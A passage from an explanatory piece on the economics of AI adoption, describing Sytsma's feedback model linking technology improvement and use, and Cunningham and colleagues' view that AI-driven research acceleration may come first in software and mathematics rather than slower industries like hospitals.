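Here β is how strongly wider use improves the technology, ρ is how strongly better technology widens use, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the rates at which the leads in technology and in use would otherwise fade. If both leads fade at 0.2 a year, the right-hand side is 0.04, so values of β and ρ just above 0.2 are enough. Sytsma tests values from 0 to 1 because there is no past technology from which to estimate them. The model also assumes that AI can replace all human labour and that people can deploy it reliably. It shows how slow adoption could cause a country to lose its lead, but does not estimate how much AI companies lose today when hospitals are slow to adopt AI.

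A lack of data from slower industries would probably do little harm to AI research itself. Hospital records would help a developer build better medical AI, but to automate research it most needs data on coding and experiments, which its own staff and software customers already produce in large amounts. AI systems can also help to design new training tasks. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think progress is more likely to accelerate in the near term in areas such as software and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, than across the whole economy. If they are right, AI could speed up its own development for some time without much data from slower industries, while medical AI would improve only as fast as hospitals let developers learn from its use.
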